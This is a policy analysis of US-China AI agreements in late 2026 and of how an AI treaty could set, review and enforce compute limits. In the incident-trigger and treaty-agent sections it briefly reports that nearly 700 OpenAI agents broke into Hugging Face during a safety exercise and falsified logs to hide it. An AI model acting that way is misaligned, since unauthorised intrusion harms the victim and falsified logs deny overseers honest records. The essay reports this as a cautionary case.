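Presidents Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington on 25 September with two arrangements on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements from both capitals, which describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Before the summit, Trump had written that SI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it also didn't specify which incidents would justify a message or what each side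 would share.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government that ignored these practices would break no obligation. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) adds that the channel between the two countries would let either alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. The warning would therefore have to come from the government with the most reason to withhold it.

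Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi spoke more generally, calling for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails", which Bessent did not mention. A treaty restricting superintelligence would need to define it, but the same article reports Trump as saying that the leaders had not gone into a definition.

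Specialists had not expected more than the September results. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought they might be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Other initiatives are at an earlier stage. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for an international framework in 2027, when his successor will be in office. Researchers have proposed joint action by middle powers, which are less powerful than the United States or China but have some control over the technology. For example, MacAskill advises the chip-supplying countries to form a coalition before any talks. None of these arrangements or proposals sets a binding limit on what anyone may develop.

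### Enforcement that needs no treaty

Some states can already punish a foreign AI developer because they control things it has to buy. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and on Japanese materials and equipment. South Korean firms supply most of the specialised memory. The United States also claims legal authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

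The US government decides alone how to use this power. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, remained the most advanced China could buy under licence. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Neither China nor these five countries had a vote on the rule, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

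China can threaten in return to withhold rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, because it refines most of them. InfoCom reports that in September the two governments were still working on American complaints about shortages. A country that hosts a data centre has a cruder power, since it can cut off the electricity or send in the police. Trump may reduce the number of countries that can do this. On 20 November he said that the United States would not allow data centres "to go into other countries" and threatened companies with "tremendous penalties". In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Bessent says he had not yet discussed the idea with Trump.

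A treaty would put conditions on these powers, so each holder would give something up.

| Holder | What it can do now | What a treaty could take away |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refuse chips to any country for any reason | The freedom to restrict a country that obeys the treaty |
| Netherlands and Japan | Withhold chipmaking machines and materials, often under American pressure | The freedom to decide whom to supply |
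| Taiwan and South Korea | Withhold finished chips and memory | The same, and Taiwan might have no seat in the talks |
| China | Withhold rare earths and build its own chips unobserved | The counter-threat, and secrecy about its factories |
| Countries that host data centres | Shut down or seize the machines | The right to refuse inspectors |

The United States would find its concession hard to make because the chip controls, which could enforce a safety limit, also preserve the American lead. Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A treaty that guaranteed chips to every compliant country would help enforce the limit, but the controls would no longer protect the lead. HeadTopics reports that Trump has suggested China might buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. China would then have better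 chips but remain about as far behind as before.

Export controls also have practical limits. They work slowly, and they stop new chips but not those already delivered. Other countries can't easily use them against the United States, because those that could withhold machines or memory rely on it for their defence. The power that the controls give the United States may not last either. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. He had an interest in saying so. If China is moving towards making its own chips and will catch up sooner than he thinks, the United States could get more in exchange for its chip controls now than later, much as it judged in 1964 that its bargaining power over satellites was near its peak.

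### How a fixed limit loosens by itself

A fixed treaty limit on training computation, or compute, permits more capable AI models each year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol did not face this difficulty, since a tonne of CFCs does the same damage every year.

*Effective compute* measures this. It is the amount of computing that would have been needed, with the methods in use when the treaty began, to get the same result. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years

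effective compute = cap × gᵗ

In December 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that g was about 6, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Scher and colleagues used 3 in their draft treaty. The table applies these values to that draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. Its last column gives the ceiling that would keep effective compute at its original level.

| Yearly gain | Effective compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Ceiling needed after 3 years |
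|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times | 1 times | 1 times | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6 | 6 times | 36 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 50 | 50 times | 2,500 times | 125,000 times | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

These gains would also weaken the monitoring of chips. After three years of sixfold annual gains, the 16 H100 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored could do in less than four days what once would have taken them about two years. With threefold annual gains, they would need about four weeks. Lowering the ceiling would then achieve little unless inspectors also tracked much smaller groups of chips, which are far more numerous and easier to hide.

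These figures probably overstate what a secret developer could do. Some efficiency gains may work only in very large training runs, and some come from better training data, including text written by stronger models. The treaty would restrict both. But the calculation leaves out improvements made after training, such as giving a model more time to work on each problem. Epoch's range is also too wide for a treaty to rely on the middle of it.

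A ban on research into training methods could slow the rate at which better methods loosen the compute ceiling. If a ban halved the pace, so that a sixfold gain took two years instead of one, effective compute would grow about 15-fold in three years instead of 216-fold. Researchers usually try an idea on small models, keep what works and repeat the test on larger ones, so the compute ceiling would also help by preventing the largest tests.

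A research ban is much harder to police than a limit on chips. A large training run needs buildings, electricity and thousands of machines, while a small team can test ideas on modest equipment and pass on what it learns in conversation. Inspectors would have to monitor people's work, including much ordinary computer science. The ban would also favour the leading companies and their governments, which would keep any discoveries they had made but not disclosed before it began. Even so, a ban that stopped only open publication and large organised teams could slow progress, because most of the people who now improve AI methods do so openly as their job.

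### What sets off a review

Nobody can dispute whether a review date has arrived, which suits weak states that may lack the means to prove that any other condition has been met. But drafters have to choose the date without knowing how fast the technology will advance. With sixfold yearly gains, a review every three years, as in MIRI's drafts, would come after the ceiling had loosened by a factor of 216, while a yearly review would limit the loosening to a factor of six. Yearly talks, however, would keep companies uncertain about the rules and wear out small countries' diplomats. A known date can also affect behaviour before it arrives, as when the E3 used snapback shortly before it expired.

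A capability trigger follows the danger more closely. The treaty might require a review when a model can do a stated amount of research without help, or break into well-defended computer networks. But the developer and its government will know first that a model has reached the threshold, and they can postpone the test, run it badly or keep the model inside the company. Drafters could reduce this risk by letting any one of several national testing institutes declare that a model had reached the threshold, and by guaranteeing those institutes access to unreleased models. They could also set the threshold low, because the leading state may no longer be interested in the result if the review comes too late, whereas holding it too early would only waste a conference. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be useful preparation, because governments that run the same tests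 have less to argue about.

Incidents get the attention of politicians who ignore technical measurements, much as the ozone hole did in the 1980s. The specialists VOA interviewed disagree about which incidents should count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources is a likely reason to notify the other government. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a treaty required a review after such incidents, the 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by nearly 700 OpenAI agents would have triggered one under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

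Governments would also have to find out about incidents before they could report them. Triolo says both countries first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious cases. A government that expects an incident to bring stricter limits also has a motive to hide it. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents in research from deliberate attacks. The distinction matters for a treaty because all the parties may want to learn what went wrong in an accident, but a government accused of an attack would sit in the review and deny the attack.

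A treaty can use all three triggers if each starts a different process. The date should guarantee a full review, because it is the only trigger that no government can conceal. A capability finding should bring that review forward. An incident is better used to start a quick technical inquiry, since a state that disliked the original terms might otherwise use any accident to reopen all of them.

### If the talks fail

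Most of the historical agreements stayed in force when the parties failed to agree on new terms. There is a good argument for the same default in an AI treaty. If the treaty prevents a catastrophe, a failed conference should not end it, and companies and inspectors need to know which rules apply afterward. But a fixed compute ceiling becomes looser over time, because better algorithms let developers build more capable AI with the same compute. A government that wants more freedom to develop AI can therefore get it by staying in the treaty and refusing to agree to new terms.

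In the earlier numerical illustration, the treaty's lapse protected the weaker state by returning it to its old position. AI makes that return less likely. If the leading state has used the interim period to build more data centres and better models, the end of the treaty frees it to race from a stronger position, so its partners have more to fear from a lapse than it does. Lapse is a reasonable default for privileges, such as extra votes or exclusive access to chips, but a treaty can treat safety limits differently, because letting them lapse by default is dangerous.

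The third option is for limits to tighten automatically, as with the Montreal Protocol's 50% cut. An AI agreement could lower its limit by a fixed factor each year, so states that wanted to stop it from falling would have to persuade the others.

The factor is hard to choose because the right one depends on how fast efficiency improves. If the ceiling falls threefold a year and efficiency also improves threefold, effective compute stays constant. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, effective compute grows eightfold in three years, compared with 216-fold under a fixed ceiling. If efficiency does not improve at all, the treaty is 27 times stricter than intended after three years. A sixfold yearly cut would lower a ceiling of 10²⁴ below 10²², MIRI's threshold for training without permission, in a little over two and a half years. University researchers would then need permission for work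 that the original text did not restrict.

Automatic tightening also gives companies and their governments a growing reason to leave. A modest yearly cut that could be paused if independent measurements show that efficiency has stalled would avoid the worst of both errors. Governments that have not yet accepted any ceiling would still find this hard to agree to.

### Who can block a change

The argument for giving the United States and China a veto is that neither is likely to accept limits that others can rewrite. The great powers made the same argument for their own veto in San Francisco.

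The effect of a veto depends on what happens to the ceiling if the council doesn't agree. If the old ceiling continues, a state that wants a looser one can veto a cut. If the ceiling falls unless the council votes to hold it, the veto works the other way, as it did in snapback, and either country can force the cut by blocking the vote. A government might force a cut for selfish reasons. A country whose researchers had secretly found better training methods would gain from a lower ceiling, because it could do more than its rival with the same computing.

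Group majorities would spread the power more widely. Under the Montreal rule, a change needs support from most developing countries and most industrialised ones. An AI treaty could divide its members into states that supply chips or host large data centres and states that do neither. The effect would depend on the size of the first group. If it contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. If it also included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, those three could outvote the two leading powers, which would probably refuse to sign. A compromise would let either leading power block a loosening of the rules alone, but require both to block a tightening. Neither could then single-handedly preserve a ceiling that everyone else thought too high, and each would know that its rival could not relax the rules without its consent.

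Under this arrangement, each of them must trust the other not to side with the majority. Both are more likely to accept that if the terms can be adjusted only slightly each year than if they can be tightened without limit.

### What can change without ratification

The main argument for adjustments is speed. All five permanent members ratified the enlargement of the Security Council within 21 months, which was quick for a Charter amendment. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a compute ceiling would loosen by a factor of about 23 in that time. The first Montreal adjustments took effect in less than nine months, during which the ceiling would loosen by a factor of about four. Both procedures are slow by the standards of AI, but adjustment would keep the ceiling much closer to what the parties had agreed.

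But legislatures would be consenting to limits they have not seen. In 2006 a US federal appeals court held that a later decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, was not law that American courts could enforce. The judges doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body so freely. Senators asked to approve an AI treaty would be aware that AI involves more money than pesticides.

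The terms best suited to adjustment without ratification are numbers and technical lists, such as the training ceiling, the size at which a group of chips needs monitoring, the tests that count as evidence of a capability, and the forms companies fill in after an incident. Changes to terms that distribute power, such as votes, penalties, the conditions for force, and the rules for leaving, should need ratification. A research ban is harder to classify because adding a topic to the forbidden list looks technical but can make a scientist's existing work illegal.

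States would more readily grant the power to adjust the ceiling if the size of each adjustment were limited. A treaty might let its council lower the ceiling by up to a factor of ten in a year and require an amendment for anything larger. That would keep pace with a sixfold gain but not a fiftyfold one. The council's power to raise the ceiling might be much smaller.

### When the leading state no longer needs the bargain

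All these terms depend on the leading state still wanting the agreement when the review comes. In the earlier illustration, the powerful state had reason to keep its promise only while its position outside the agreement, worth 4 a year at first, was worth less than the 5 it got from revised terms. It would have that reason for about four and a half years if its outside position improved by 5% a year, but for only one year if it improved by 25% a year.

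AI might shift the balance of power quickly, because a country that automates research could improve its economy, its weapons and its next AI system at the same time. The shift would also be hard for other countries to see. The United States detected the Soviet Union's unannounced first atomic test from traces in the air, but a breakthrough inside an AI company leaves no such trace. The other parties to an agreement might learn that the leading state had outgrown it only when that state refused to comply.

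If a ban stops everyone from developing stronger systems, no state becomes strong enough to ignore the rest, and the leading state's advantage stays about the same. The danger returns when the ban ends, because the country with the most chips and experience will move first. A joint project like MacAskill's poses this danger from the start, because its purpose is to develop the technology.

McGuire's remark about China suggests that Chinese and American expectations could also make a permanent treaty harder to reach. If China expects to catch up, it has little reason to accept terms that record its present inferiority, and the United States has little reason to promise equality if it expects to pull further ahead. Both can hold these beliefs at once, and both would then prefer a short agreement that is easy to leave, so an interim treaty may still be possible.

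The most direct remedy is to deliver part of the revision at the start. The leading state could hand over chips, voting rights or copies of existing models when the others sign, instead of promising equal access later. The other states would then rely less on its goodwill. But it could not take back the knowledge they gained if they broke the agreement, and spreading advanced models creates dangers of its own. Making the exchange in small steps reduces the risk to each side as long as no single step matters too much, but a sudden advance in AI would be a step that does.

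Negotiators could also try to preserve mutual dependence, because the leading state will keep listening to partners that service its chipmaking machines and house a large share of its computing. Shutdown controls that need several countries' renewed permission serve the same purpose. The present trend is toward less dependence, if Trump means what he said about keeping data centres at home and China succeeds in replacing foreign chips.

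A newer proposal is to build AI agents that obey treaties. A government would do its military, scientific and administrative work with systems trained to refuse any instruction that breaks an agreement the government has signed. A future president who wanted to defy the treaty could not use these systems to do so. If this worked, it would improve on earlier remedies because it would restrain the state from inside when outside pressure was weakest.

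Other governments would need to verify that the agents had been trained this way and that no unrestricted copy existed. The owner could also retrain them. The agents might also have to interpret disputed terms. Lawyers for the major powers could not agree on whether the United States was still a "participant" in the Iran deal, and an agent that settled such a question would either follow its own government's reading or overrule that government. Few states would put an agent that could overrule them in charge of anything important. Current systems are also not reliable enough. VOA reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

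Even an AI agent that always obeyed the treaty would do little to enforce most promises of revision. A state that attends the review, rejects every proposal and keeps its privileges has usually broken no rule, so the agent would have nothing to refuse. The agent would help only if the treaty itself ended the privileges on a set date or after a specified event. Obedient agents therefore add more to a treaty with a strong default rule of this kind than to one that relies on negotiation in good faith.

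### Binding terms now, a framework first, or neither

The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows which limits would work. Governments cannot reliably verify chips from a distance, estimates of efficiency gains range from none to fiftyfold, and a badly placed ceiling might discredit the whole idea. A serious accident could also change what leaders are willing to accept. But waiting would affect states differently. The leading state may be stronger in five years, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea may find that others have learned to do without their products. The number of chips outside any international register also keeps growing, which makes a complete count harder. By waiting, states that expect to lose leverage would give up the same advantage that critics of the NPT lost in 1995, without getting even a declaration in return.

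Adopting binding terms now would use that leverage while it exists, but governments that do not want such terms would have to accept them. Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" rules out an early ceiling unless he changes his mind, and pressing for one might produce either no agreement or one with exemptions as wide as those in the Council of Europe's convention. A narrow, short-term agreement is more plausible. It could require each party to report large training runs and serious incidents for three years, without limiting development, and then lapse unless renewed. Three years of reports would give the parties data for choosing a ceiling, and they would lose little beyond further reports if the agreement lapsed.

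A *framework convention* sets general duties and creates a permanent meeting of the parties, but leaves specific limits to later protocols that each state can join or refuse. The ozone treaties followed this pattern. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no limits on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol added them about thirty months later. The climate treaties followed the same pattern with less success. Governments adopted a framework in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, with binding cuts for industrialised countries, in 1997. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target.

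The ozone and climate agreements shared a legal design but little else. Ozone had few producers, cheap substitutes and clear benefits for a country that acted alone, while cutting greenhouse gases meant changing the whole energy supply. AI resembles ozone in having few companies and chip suppliers, but it has as much money at stake as climate, and a military rivalry that neither had. A framework would therefore bring in many states and give the weaker ones a seat, but there is no strong reason to expect protocols with real limits to follow quickly. Even thirty months could be too long. With sixfold gains a year, developers would multiply their effective compute by about 88 in that time on unchanged computing budgets, and their budgets have been growing.

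Drafters can give a framework agreement more substance by attaching protocols at the start. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons, came with three protocols, and a state could join only by accepting at least two. This rule ensures that every member takes on some obligations, but it has not made later protocols easy to agree on. Members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so any one government can hold up a result.

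An AI framework on this model might begin with one protocol on reporting incidents and another on registering chips. The United States and China have already accepted the idea behind incident reporting. Chip registration would require each to show its rival how much computing power it has, and where, before either had agreed to any limit. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan's survey of uranium.
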